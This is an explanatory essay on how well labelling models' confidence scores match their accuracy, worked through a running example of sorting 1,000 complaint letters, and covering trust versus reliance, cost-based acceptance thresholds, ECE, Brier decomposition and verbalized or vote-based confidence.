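# Calibration of model confidence in human-AI workflows, and its effect on trust

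## Confidence, calibration and trust when people and models share a task

Annotation means attaching labels to data, such as a topic to a text, a box to an object in a photograph, or a cell type to a cell. Models now do much of this work, and many give each label a confidence score, which is the model's estimate of the probability that the label is correct. Calibration is how closely these scores match the model's actual accuracy. It matters because people use the scores to decide which labels to accept, check or reject. Suppose a consumer agency has 1,000 complaint letters to sort by topic. A model labels every letter and scores each label, but an expert has time to check only 200.

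Accuracy is the share of labels that are right, which in practice means that they match a reference label, usually one that experts have agreed on. Suppose the model labels 835 of the 1,000 letters correctly and its confidence scores fall into three bands. The table compares a calibrated model with an overconfident one that produces the same labels but gives them higher confidence scores.

| Score from the calibrated model | Score from the overconfident model | Letters | Right | Wrong |
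|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| 80% | 97% | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| 60% | 90% | 200 | 120 | 80 |

The calibrated model gives 300 letters a confidence of 80% and is right on 240 of them, which is 80%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses the same definition, under which 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are expected to be correct. The overconfident model gives the same 300 letters a confidence of 97%, which is 17 points too high.

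Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well a score separates right labels from wrong ones, whatever its numerical level. The two models discriminate equally well because they rank the letters in the same order. If the expert checks the 200 letters with the lowest scores, she reads the same letters under either model, finding 80 errors and missing 85. A random 200 would have contained about 33 errors. If the number of letters she can check is fixed, calibration does not affect which ones she should read.

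The difference between the calibrated and overconfident scores matters when the agency needs to estimate how many of the 800 unchecked labels are wrong. The calibrated scores give an estimate of 85 errors (5% of 500 plus 20% of 300), while the overconfident scores give 14. An agency willing to tolerate 20 errors would therefore stop checking if it relied on the overconfident scores, and would end up with more than four times its limit.

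A model can also fail in the opposite way, by being well calibrated without separating its right labels from its wrong ones. If 83.5% of a model's labels are right and it gives every letter a score of 83.5%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give the expert no reason to open one letter before another. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the general point that one can learn from calibrated predictions how many events will occur, but not which ones. It adds that calibration is useful only to someone who cares equally about each event. If a misfiled report of a gas leak is much worse than a misfiled billing dispute, a correct count of errors will not reassure the agency much.

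### Three ways of sharing the work

Sending the 200 least certain letters to an expert is one possible arrangement. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, derive most human-AI teams from three basic workflows, which they call assistance, combination and delegation.

In assistance, the model advises and the person decides. For example, a radiologist may consult a computer-vision system before reading a scan. The expert also works this way if she opens a letter, sees "billing, 60%" and then enters the topic she thinks is correct. The confidence score can improve the final label only by changing what she does.

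In combination, the person and the model judge separately, and a rule such as a vote, a weighted average or a further model merges their answers. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a search for supernovae that merged volunteers' classifications of images with those of a neural network. The agency could do the same by having the expert label letters without seeing the model's answer, then weighing the model's score against her track record on each topic. The model's calibration would directly affect the merged label. If its score is 97% when it should be 80%, the rule will favor the model's answer over hers too often, even if she never sees the score.

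In delegation, each item goes to one party, who decides alone. Online content moderation commonly works this way, with a model handling the obviously prohibited material and people handling the ambiguous cases. Routing means using the confidence score to decide where each item goes. Coverage is the share of items that the agency accepts automatically, which is 80% for the letters. Nalisnick and colleagues prove theorems about how combining and delegating affect calibration, and they point out that delegation moves the burden onto whatever component chooses between person and model.

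Real jobs often mix assistance and delegation. The expert who receives 200 letters also gets assistance if the software shows her the model's labels; otherwise she labels the letters unaided. Sometimes the person herself decides what to delegate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, distinguish between a person who sees the model's recommendation before deciding and one who must choose whether to hand over a case without seeing the model's answer. They regard this blind delegation as a stricter test of trust, and note that it also happens outside laboratories, for example when someone has to assign work in advance or when the model's answer arrives late.

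Whose trust matters depends on the workflow. Suppose software accepts 800 of 1,000 letters because their scores exceed a threshold, and an expert reads the other 200. No annotator reviews the 800, so the only relevant judgment about them is made by whoever set the threshold. An experiment on how annotators react to scores therefore applies to the 200 letters the expert reads and has little bearing on the rest.

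### Trust, reliance and the quality of the labels

When an expert sees "billing, 60%", her attitude towards the model is a matter of trust, and whether she enters "billing" is a matter of reliance. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), trust involves a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, while reliance concerns whether people act on that party's advice. Lee and See would probably class this willingness as an intention, which they place between attitude and behaviour, but both papers separate trust from what the person finally does. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording decisions.

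Trust and reliance can diverge in either direction. Lee and See describe operators who trust a system but don't use it because they lack the time to engage it, find the effort greater than the benefit, or have more confidence in their own skill. An annotator with 200 letters to label in one afternoon may do the opposite and accept labels she doubts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, adds the case of someone who trusts a system highly because it tends to agree with her, without having assessed its advice. A higher score on a trust questionnaire is thus fairly weak evidence about reliance, and it doesn't show whether the reliance was wise.

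Researchers usually cite Lee and See for the idea that trust should match a system's reliability, although Lee and See credit it to earlier work by Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Moray in 1994. They advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They define overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, which can lead to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They define distrust as trust that falls short of a system's capabilities, which can lead to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

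Lee and See also call the match between trust and capability "calibration", which is a continuing source of confusion. A model's calibration relates its scores to outcomes, while calibration of trust relates a person's attitude to what the system can do. An annotator may well accept every label from a model whose scores are perfectly calibrated. Lee and See's counterpart to discrimination is resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. An annotator who regards the model as "right about five times in six" on every letter has well-calibrated trust but no resolution, much like a model that scores every letter at 83.5%. This is why Zhang and colleagues insist that calibrating trust case by case is a different goal from enhancing it. Telling the annotator that the model is 83.5% accurate overall may raise her trust, but it will not help her find the 165 bad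 labels.

*Trust in automation* has "appropriate reliance" in its subtitle, but a later review, *Explain To Decide* (2023), observes that Lee and See never define the term. Under the definition now common, a person relies appropriately when she accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. If the expert accepts all 200 labels that reach her, she over-relies on the 80 that are wrong.

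Appropriate reliance is hard to measure from final decisions alone. Suppose the expert labels the 200 letters without looking at the model's labels, with 95% accuracy. She will agree with about 114 of the model's 120 right labels and replace nearly all of its wrong ones. Judged by a tally of final decisions, her reliance on the model would look highly appropriate, even though she never saw its labels. Raees and Papangelis find three competing views of how to deal with this. Under what they call the traditional view, researchers use the tally and accept the ambiguity. Under the appropriateness view, which they trace to Schemmer and colleagues, people answer once before seeing the advice and once after. Researchers then count only the cases where either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both, and check whether the person's final answer was right. Under a rarer dominance view,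 from Cabitza and colleagues, researchers assess whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. The "appropriate reliance" reported in two experiments can therefore refer to different quantities.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises a deeper objection, that the common definition of appropriate reliance grades people on luck. Suppose two letters look alike to the expert, and the model labels both "billing" with 95% confidence. She accepts both labels, and one turns out to be wrong. Under the common definition, which Fok and Weld call outcome-graded, she relied appropriately on one label and over-relied on the other, although she had no way of telling the two cases apart. They propose a strategy-graded definition, under which reliance is appropriate when a person accepts advice from a model she should expect to outperform her, and inappropriate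 when she defers to one she should expect to do worse.

This second definition seems the better guide to how an annotator should behave. A calibrated score gives her the model's expected accuracy on letters like this one, but she also needs to compare it with her own expected accuracy, which she may misjudge. The outcome-graded definition is more practical for scoring an experiment because it requires only the reference labels and a record of what people did.

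Even perfect reliance on a model does not guarantee good labels. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two imaginary people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with help from a model that is right only 10% of the time. Alone, Avery is 80% accurate and Blake 50%. Both can tell perfectly when the model is right, so they follow it then and otherwise answer for themselves. Avery ends up 82% accurate and Blake 55%, because each has only their own skill to use on the other nine images in ten. People can also produce good labels without relying on the model at all. The expert who covered up the model's labels got 190 out of 200 right, but had to do all the work. An experiment that shows people calibrated scores may therefore find that they trust the model more, that their trust is better placed, or that the labels improve, and none of these findings implies either of the others.

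### What a calibrated score means

Calibration makes a model's confidence interpretable in a narrow sense, as a frequency. If the model is calibrated, about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. Anyone with reference labels can check this by collecting the letters that the model scored at about 80% and counting how many it labeled correctly. An uncalibrated 80% may still rank a letter correctly among others, but it can't be read as the share of labels that are right.

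The frequency describes a group of letters, since any single label is either right or wrong, not 80% right. In their survey of the theory, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) present calibration as a way to interpret predicted probabilities when we can observe only outcomes. In their account, a model's probabilities describe a hypothetical world, and different measures of calibration error quantify how easily certain statistical tests can tell that world from the real one.

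A stated confidence of 80% can be accurate for a set of cases as a whole but wrong for groups within it. Suppose a model labels 300 letters with 80% confidence and gets 240 right, so it is perfectly calibrated across the set. If 200 of the letters are typed and 100 are handwritten, it could be right on 180 of the typed letters (90%) and 60 of the handwritten ones (60%). Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem, and Nalisnick and colleagues build it into their definition, under which a predictor is calibrated only with respect to some way of grouping the cases. Zhang and colleagues told participants in their experiment that the model was "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". Even with wording this clear, an annotator holding a handwritten letter might reasonably take "similar" to mean other handwritten letters, but calibration by score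 guarantees a frequency only among letters with similar scores.

The score also doesn't explain why the model chose the label. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) distinguishes an interpretation, which relates an output to the system's purpose and the user's goals, from an explanation, which describes the mechanism that produced the output. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's programming detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. Similarly, an expert who sees a calibrated score of 60% on a letter can infer that labels with this score are wrong four times in ten, so she should read the letter. She can't learn from the score that the model relied on the word "invoice" in a complaint about a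 late delivery.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published Broniatowski's paper, makes a similar distinction in its guidance *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). The guidance defines explainability in terms of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability in terms of the meaning of its output in the context of its purpose. But it also treats why a system made a decision as part of interpretability, and a calibrated score does not meet that broader standard.

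Guo and colleagues made an early case that calibrated confidence aids interpretability. They argued that people have a natural intuition for probabilities, and that a good confidence estimate gives them extra information about whether to trust a network whose decisions are otherwise hard to interpret. This argument needs separate evidence about how people read probabilities. Under Broniatowski's definition, what a number means to its user also depends on what she wants to do with it. A label that is right 80% of the time may be good enough for a yearly chart of complaint topics but far too unreliable for deciding which letters go to the gas-safety team tonight.

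## What calibration error means for the person who acts on a score

If the expert can check exactly 200 letters, only the order of the scores matters. An agency without a fixed quota can pay for more checks or fewer, so it has to decide how high a score must be before a letter skips the expert. That decision depends on the scores' numerical values, so calibration error costs the agency money in this case.

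### When to accept a label unchecked

Suppose a wrong label costs the agency L, and a check costs c and always finds any error. If a label has probability p of being right, accepting it unchecked costs (1 − p)L on average, while checking it costs c. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p)L is less than c, that is, when p exceeds 1 − c/L. If an error costs as much as ten checks, the threshold is 0.9. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, proves that if the scores are calibrated, no other rule using the score alone has a lower expected cost than this one.

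Without calibration, the rule can accept labels that need checking or send the expert labels that don't. If the model is overconfident, labels with a stated confidence of 95% might be right only 80% of the time. They pass the threshold, and the errors left in the data cost an average of 2 per label, when a check would have cost 1. If the model is underconfident, labels with a stated confidence of 85% might be right 97% of the time. The expert wastes time checking them at a cost of 1 each, when accepting them would have cost an average of 0.3.

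For the 1,000 complaint letters, acting on the overconfident scores costs more than ignoring the scores and checking every letter, which would cost 1,000. With the calibrated scores (95%, 80% and 60%), the agency accepts 500 letters, 25 of them wrong, and checks the other 500, for a total cost of 750. With the overconfident scores (99%, 97% and 90%), it accepts 800 letters, 85 of them wrong, and checks 200, for a total cost of 1,050.

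The agency would also have budgeted the wrong amount, because the overconfident scores imply 14 accepted errors and a total cost of 340. Simeone's lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describe two separate benefits of calibration. Someone who acts on calibrated scores at face value makes the best possible use of the scores alone, and she can also rely on them to predict her average payoff.

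Brom measured such losses for Laya, an open-weight model, on the task of sorting short Portuguese requests by what the user wanted. When an error was counted as being as bad as ten checks, using Laya's original scores led to an average loss of 0.99 checks per request, almost the same as checking everything. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's scores with one fitted number, reduced the loss to 0.79. When an error was counted as being as bad as 100 checks, the same correction reduced the loss from 3.04 to 1.28, which is still worse than checking everything. Brom notes that a single correction may not fix the very highest scores, which are the ones a 99% threshold depends on.

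The rule assumes that checks are perfect. If the expert leaves 5% of checked labels wrong, each check costs c + 0.05L, which is 1.5 in the example, and the threshold falls to 85%, which means accepting more labels unchecked. The rule also assumes that all errors cost the same, which is false when some of the letters report gas leaks.

### Expected calibration error and the reliability diagram

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual one-number summary of miscalibration. Labels with similar scores are grouped into bins, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by each bin's share of the labels. The formula is ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, where n_b is the number of labels in bin b and n is the total. Here is the calculation for another model that labels 1,000 letters.

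| Stated confidence | Letters | Observed accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 85% | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 75% | 300 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 55% | 200 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.075, so the scores are off by 7.5 percentage points on average. This model is overconfident in its two higher bands and underconfident in the lowest, but ECE doesn't measure the direction of the error.

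A reliability diagram shows the direction of calibration error, which ECE omits. It plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and observed accuracy on the vertical axis, with one point per bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of labels in each bin, so a good diagram also includes a histogram of the scores to show those weights.

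A reader can draw a vertical and a horizontal line at her threshold. Points in the lower right are labels she would accept but should check, and points in the upper left are labels she would check but could safely accept. At a threshold of 90%, the model in the table has one point in the lower right, at 95% stated and 85% observed. The other two points are also off the diagonal, but their stated and observed values are both below 90%, so those letters would go to the expert even if the model were well calibrated.

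A misstated score changes a decision only if the threshold lies between the stated confidence and the true accuracy. The extra loss is then L times the distance from the true accuracy to the threshold, which is at most L times the gap between the stated confidence and the true accuracy. Miscalibration therefore adds an average loss of at most L × ECE per label. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound for decisions between two actions.

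This is only an upper limit, and often a loose one. For the model in the table, the limit is 0.75 per letter when L = 10, but the actual extra loss is 0.25, from accepting 500 letters at an average loss of 1.5 each instead of checking them at 1 each. When L = 5, the threshold drops to 80% and there is no extra loss, because letters that are right 85% of the time are worth accepting anyway. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives a starker example. A forecaster says 40% when the chance of rain is really 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing from the miscalibration.

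### The constant score and the Brier score

Giving every letter the same score can lower a model's ECE, but it doesn't help anyone choose which letters to check. If the model in the table gave every letter 75.5%, its overall accuracy, its ECE would fall from 0.075 to zero. Anyone who picks models by ECE alone could end up with one like this.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalizes both miscalibration and poor discrimination. For confidence scores, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the expected score is lowest only when the stated probability is the true one. Some papers, including Brom's, sum the squared differences over every possible label instead of scoring only the chosen one, so their figures are not comparable with the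 ones below.

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration term − discrimination term + uncertainty term

The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with equal scores. Forecasters call this term "reliability", although a high value means poor calibration. The discrimination term, or resolution, is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. The uncertainty term is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate.

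| Scores for the same 1,000 labels | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Uncertainty term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 75% and 55%, as stated | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.185 | 0.181 |
| 85%, 70% and 60%, after recalibration | 0 | 0.010 | 0.185 | 0.175 |
| 75.5% for every letter | 0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.185 |

The miscalibrated scores beat the constant score, the reverse of their ranking by ECE. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the general condition that a forecast is useful if its discrimination term is larger than its calibration term. Murphy's formula for these terms is exact only for scores that take a few distinct values. For continuous scores, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, calculate the terms by comparing rows like those in the table. Their calibration term is the improvement from recalibrating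 the scores, and their discrimination term is the recalibrated scores' advantage over a constant score.

A weather forecaster can't reduce the uncertainty term, because it depends on how often it rains. For a labeling model, the term depends on how often the model is right, so it is fixed only while the labels stay the same. A model with 95% accuracy that gives every label a score of 95% gets a Brier score of 0.048, far better than any row in the table, although its scores don't distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones at all. When two models differ in accuracy, a lower Brier score is therefore weak evidence of better confidence scores, and its components are worth examining separately.

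The Brier score also equals the average cost of yes-or-no decisions when every threshold from 0 to 100% carries equal weight. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) uses this known result. Accuracy puts all the weight on a threshold of 50%. ECE doesn't correspond to any weighting of thresholds, so it isn't a reliable way to rank models by the cost of the decisions they lead to. Equal weights are a strange assumption too, because half of them fall on thresholds below 50%, which suit only an agency where an error costs less than two checks. Schneider and colleagues propose weighting the thresholds by how plausible they are for the work in question.

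Two perfectly calibrated models with the same Brier score can differ in value. Suppose both are right on 800 of 1,000 letters. Model A scores 500 letters at 90% and 500 at 70%, while model B scores 200 at 100% and 800 at 75%. Their discrimination terms are equal. If avoiding an error is worth ten checks, A saves nothing compared with checking everything, and B saves 200 checks. If avoiding an error is worth five checks, A saves the equivalent of 250 checks and B still saves 200. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes the same point with two imaginary systems for finding blast cells in medical images, one of which is better at a threshold of 25% and the other at 50%.

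### Gaps that cancel, and the kinds of calibration

ECE compares average confidence with average accuracy in each bin, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model scores 100 labels at 92% and gets 98 right, then scores another 100 at 98% and gets 92 right. If all 200 labels fall in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, and the gap is zero. An agency that accepts labels scored above 95% and checks the rest would accept the less accurate group and check the more accurate one.

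Errors can also cancel between labels with identical scores. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a model that diagnoses one of two diseases, always with 60% confidence. It is right 20% of the time when it diagnoses one disease and always right when it diagnoses the other. Its overall accuracy is 60%, so the ECE is zero, although the score is 40 points off for each diagnosis. Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version in ResNet-50, an image classifier, when it sorted photographs into ten categories. Among labels with scores between 50% and 60%, overall accuracy matched the average confidence of 54.5%, but the labels were right about 20% of the time for one category and about 90% for another.

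The obvious remedy is to require calibration within narrower groups. Which groups matter depends on the decision.

| Kind of calibration | What it guarantees | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Of all labels scored 80%, 80% are right | Using one threshold for every label; estimating the total number of errors |
| Top-label | Of letters labeled "billing" at 80%, 80% are about billing | Setting a threshold for each topic; judging whether one topic's labels are good enough to use |
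| Class-wise | Of letters given a 4% chance of reporting a gas leak, 4% do | Finding a rare and costly topic; estimating how many letters each topic has |
| Subgroup | Of handwritten letters scored 80%, 80% are right | Treating letters from different sources differently |

The names vary between papers. Brom uses "top-label calibration" for what Gupta and Ramdas call confidence calibration. Gupta and Ramdas object that confidence calibration doesn't measure what anyone wants to know. A patient who hears "disease D, 60%" wants to know how often people with that diagnosis have D, but confidence calibration covers only the whole group of people who received any diagnosis at 60%. The objection seems right for the patient but a little too harsh in general. If every misfiled letter costs the same and the agency cares only about the total cost, confidence calibration is enough to make the acceptance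 rule the best one that uses the score alone.

Standard ECE is not enough for the agency when some errors are worse than others. Suppose that missing a gas leak is 50 times as bad as having the gas-safety team read one letter. The team should then read any letter with more than a 2% chance of reporting a leak, including one that the model scores at 93% for "billing" and 4% for "gas leak". Standard ECE uses only the 93%, but the team needs the 4% to be accurate, which requires class-wise calibration.

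Subgroup calibration matters when the agency can see a feature that the score doesn't reflect. In the earlier example, 300 letters had a score of 80%, but the model had labeled 90% of the typed ones and 60% of the handwritten ones correctly. If one error is as bad as four checks, the threshold for accepting a label is 75%. Accepting all 300 leads to 60 errors, which are as bad as 240 checks. Accepting the 200 typed letters and checking the 100 handwritten ones leads to 20 errors and 100 checks, which together are as bad as 180 checks. Researchers call a model multicalibrated if its scores are accurate within many such groups at once. Brom found that, after temperature scaling, Laya's Portuguese labels had an ECE of 0.045 overall but 0.312 for requests about dates and times.

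The groups could be divided further. Nalisnick and colleagues describe groupings that range from a single group containing every case to a separate group for each case. With a separate group for each case, a calibrated score would be the true probability for that letter given everything the model can see. But every division leaves fewer reference labels per group. Gupta and Ramdas note that calibration of the full list of probabilities, the strictest standard for a model with several possible labels, becomes infeasible to verify with as few as four or five.

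All of these kinds assume that each item has one correct label. For items on which experts disagree, *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes an alternative that compares the model's probability for each label with the share of annotators who chose it. This could help an agency decide which letters need more than one reader, but it requires many annotations per letter.

### Bins and small samples

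An estimate of ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned, which has nothing to do with the model. In Pavlovic's worked example, nine pictures give an ECE of 0.104 with five bins of equal width. With ten bins, the same predictions give 0.18, or 0.24 if a score of exactly 0.70 goes into the upper of the two bins it borders. Larger samples help, but reliability diagrams can be unstable too. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got very different diagrams. They propose using the data to choose the bins, by merging neighboring scores until accuracy never falls as the score rises. They also draw bands around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecast could deviate from it by chance.

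Chance alone can produce a nonzero ECE, because ECE counts every gap between score and observed accuracy as positive. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 25 labels a score of 80%, it will get exactly 20 right only about one time in five, and the average gap will be about 6 percentage points. In a test with 25 labels in each bin, such a model could easily have an ECE of around 0.06. With 2,500 labels per bin, the average gap at 80% shrinks to about 0.6 points.

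In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for the possible answers to a question, on 44 benchmarks averaging about 160 cases each. The median ECE was 0.168, but even a perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 0.074 on samples like these, so Jev was miscalibrated by less than the raw figure suggests. The 0.312 for Laya's requests about dates and times is probably somewhat inflated in the same way, as Brom acknowledges.

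*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that the inflation may differ from model to model, so it can distort comparisons between models as well as each model's estimate. It proposes estimating the inflation and subtracting it. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that bins with equal numbers of labels also help, because equal-width bins tend to put most of a confident model's labels into the top bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that using the uncorrected estimate to test calibration leads people to reject well-calibrated models too often. Wide bins lower the estimate, because they let opposite errors cancel. A published ECE can therefore be too high or too low, and it's hard to know which without the sample size and the bins.

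### Measures tied to the cost of a decision

An agency that knows L and c can avoid much of this by taking a sample of letters with reference labels, adding up what each model's scores would have cost at the agency's threshold, and choosing the model with the lower total. A developer whose scores serve many users with unknown costs can't do that, so theorists have looked for measures of calibration that limit the loss across many decisions at once.

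Hu and Wu start from an equivalence that *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) states in terms of swap regret. A person has swap regret if, looking back, she would have done better by consistently replacing one action with another, such as checking all the letters that she accepted. A model is calibrated if and only if nobody who takes its scores at face value has swap regret, whatever the decision. Hu and Wu use this to define Calibration Decision Loss, the most that a person could lose through miscalibration in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that it lies between the square of ECE and twice ECE. For the model with an ECE of 0.075, the loss is between 0.006 and 0.15, a range so wide that ECE is a poor guide even to the worst case.

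Rossellini and colleagues call a calibration measure actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions, and testable if one can estimate it reliably from a sample. Actionable measures are hard to estimate. Exact ECE, which uses no bins, is actionable, but it compares each score with the accuracy at precisely that score. A model with continuous scores may produce 81.37% only once, and one prediction is too few to estimate accuracy at that score. Distance from calibration, which measures how far the scores are from the nearest perfectly calibrated set, is testable but not actionable.

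The counterexample also works with letters. A model labels 1,000 letters, gets 750 right, and scores every label at 75%, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the score of every right label drops to 74.9% and the score of every wrong one rises to 75.1%, the distance from calibration is still tiny. But an agency that accepts labels scored at 75% or higher would now accept all 250 wrong labels and check all 750 right ones.

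Rossellini and colleagues propose Cutoff Calibration Error as a compromise. For every range of scores, such as "above 90%", it multiplies the gap between average confidence and accuracy by the share of labels in the range, then reports the largest result. For the model with scores of 95%, 75% and 55%, this is 0.065, from the range that covers the two upper bands. A sample is enough to estimate it well, and a small value guarantees that no other cutoff on the same scores would have done much better. The guarantee doesn't cover more unusual rules, such as checking only the letters with middling scores, but few agencies would want those.

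Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, find that restriction arbitrary. They also prove that no measure can both limit the swap regret of everyone who takes exact scores at face value and approach zero on large samples from a calibrated model. When every score in a sample is different, some rule would always have been right every time in hindsight, so even people who acted on perfectly calibrated scores appear to have done worse than they could have. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) presents another measure, rankECE, as both testable and actionable. Given that proof, it presumably relies on a weaker definition of one of those terms.

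Bairaktari and colleagues relax a different assumption, about how people use the scores. If users round a score before acting on it, many cases share each rounded value, and a sample is enough to estimate how much users could lose from miscalibration. Twice the binned ECE is already a valid upper limit on that loss, but its sampling error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels. The sampling error of the paper's own measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, shrinks at a nearly optimal rate. The agency could apply this approach by rounding 81.37% to, say, 80% before comparing it with the threshold, without knowing how the model works.

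## How labelling models state their confidence, and how well it matches their accuracy

An agency can measure the calibration of a score without knowing its source, but the source affects the score's likely errors. A score may be a probability computed inside the model, a number the model writes when asked, or the number of answers that agree. Developers have also begun to train models to return a probability for every allowed label. The agency can correct scores from any of these sources using a sample of letters that have reference labels.

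### Probabilities read from inside the model

A conventional classifier computes a number called a logit for each topic a letter could be about. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. If the logits are 5 for "billing", 2 for "delivery" and 0 for "gas leak", the probabilities are 95%, 5% and 0.6%, so the model labels the letter "billing" with 95% confidence. A language model computes probabilities the same way for its next token, which is a word or part of one. If the prompt gives each topic a number, software can read off the probability that the answer is "1", "2" or "3".

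These probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, but they are often too high. Guo et al. (2017) found that modern image classifiers were overconfident. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models' token probabilities were well calibrated on some multiple-choice tests but less reliable elsewhere. In the paper's own test, a person described a puzzle piece and a model had to find it among 24 similar ones. The token probabilities averaged 97%, but the model chose correctly only 53% of the time, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.44.

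The order of the options can also distort the probabilities. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026), a small language model chose the first option on 49% of items, though that option was correct on only 30%. According to *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026), AnyJev, a tool that turns open language models into labelers, removes this bias by rotating the options and averaging the results. This works only if the software has access to the probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki used 19 language models through online services, none of which returned usable probabilities.

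### Numbers that the model writes

Verbalized confidence avoids the access problem because the prompt asks the model to write a confidence number from 0 to 100 along with its label. In the puzzle test, Poelitz and colleagues also asked for a written estimate of the probability that each piece was correct, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.44 to 0.15.

The written estimates reflected some causes of error much better than others. As instructions went from very detailed to vague, the error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and the stated uncertainty rose with it. When lookalike pieces were available, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the stated uncertainty barely changed. A labelling model with the same weakness would be less confident about a vague letter, but not about a clear one that fits two topics.

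Models use the confidence scale differently. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had five language models and three trained people apply 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. They checked how often a human coder had assigned the same code as the model at each confidence level. For Claude Opus 4.8, agreement rose steadily from 17% at the lowest confidence to 83% at 0.9 or above. GPT-4o never gave a score above 0.9, and its agreement rose from 27% to 64%. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave more than 91% of its codes a score of at least 0.7, and its agreement was nearly flat between 0.5 and 0.9.

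A single confidence threshold for all these models would therefore work badly. A threshold of 0.9 would send all of GPT-4o's codes to a person, while one of 0.7 would accept nearly all of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. The percentages measure agreement with the human codes rather than accuracy, and an expert who judged a sample of the codes blind did not prefer the human ones overall.

Sometimes a model gives no usable confidence score. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative confidence on 55% of items, apparently as a way of declining to estimate.

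### Agreement between answers

Another approach is to label the same letter several times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence score. The answers can come from several models, or from one model with some randomness in its output. The agency pays for every extra answer, and the score can't reveal a mistake that all the answers share.

Repeated runs of one model are particularly likely to share mistakes. When Liu and colleagues ran four of their models a second time, with randomness at or near the minimum, each model gave between 71% and 99% of messages exactly the same codes as before. The models' codes exactly matched a human coder's on only 14% to 18% of messages. Repeating Jev, the commercial model that Guo, Deng and colleagues tested on 44 benchmarks, is even less informative. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of the early evidence on such models, cites a test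 in which an identical second run changed 4 of 510 labels.

Different models make more varied mistakes, but they still share many. When only one of Liu and colleagues' five models assigned a code, a human coder had also assigned it in 12% of cases. This rose to 31% for three models and 63% for all five. Agreement among models is informative, but treating a unanimous vote as 100% confidence would be badly overconfident. Replacing each vote count with the observed percentage would correct this.

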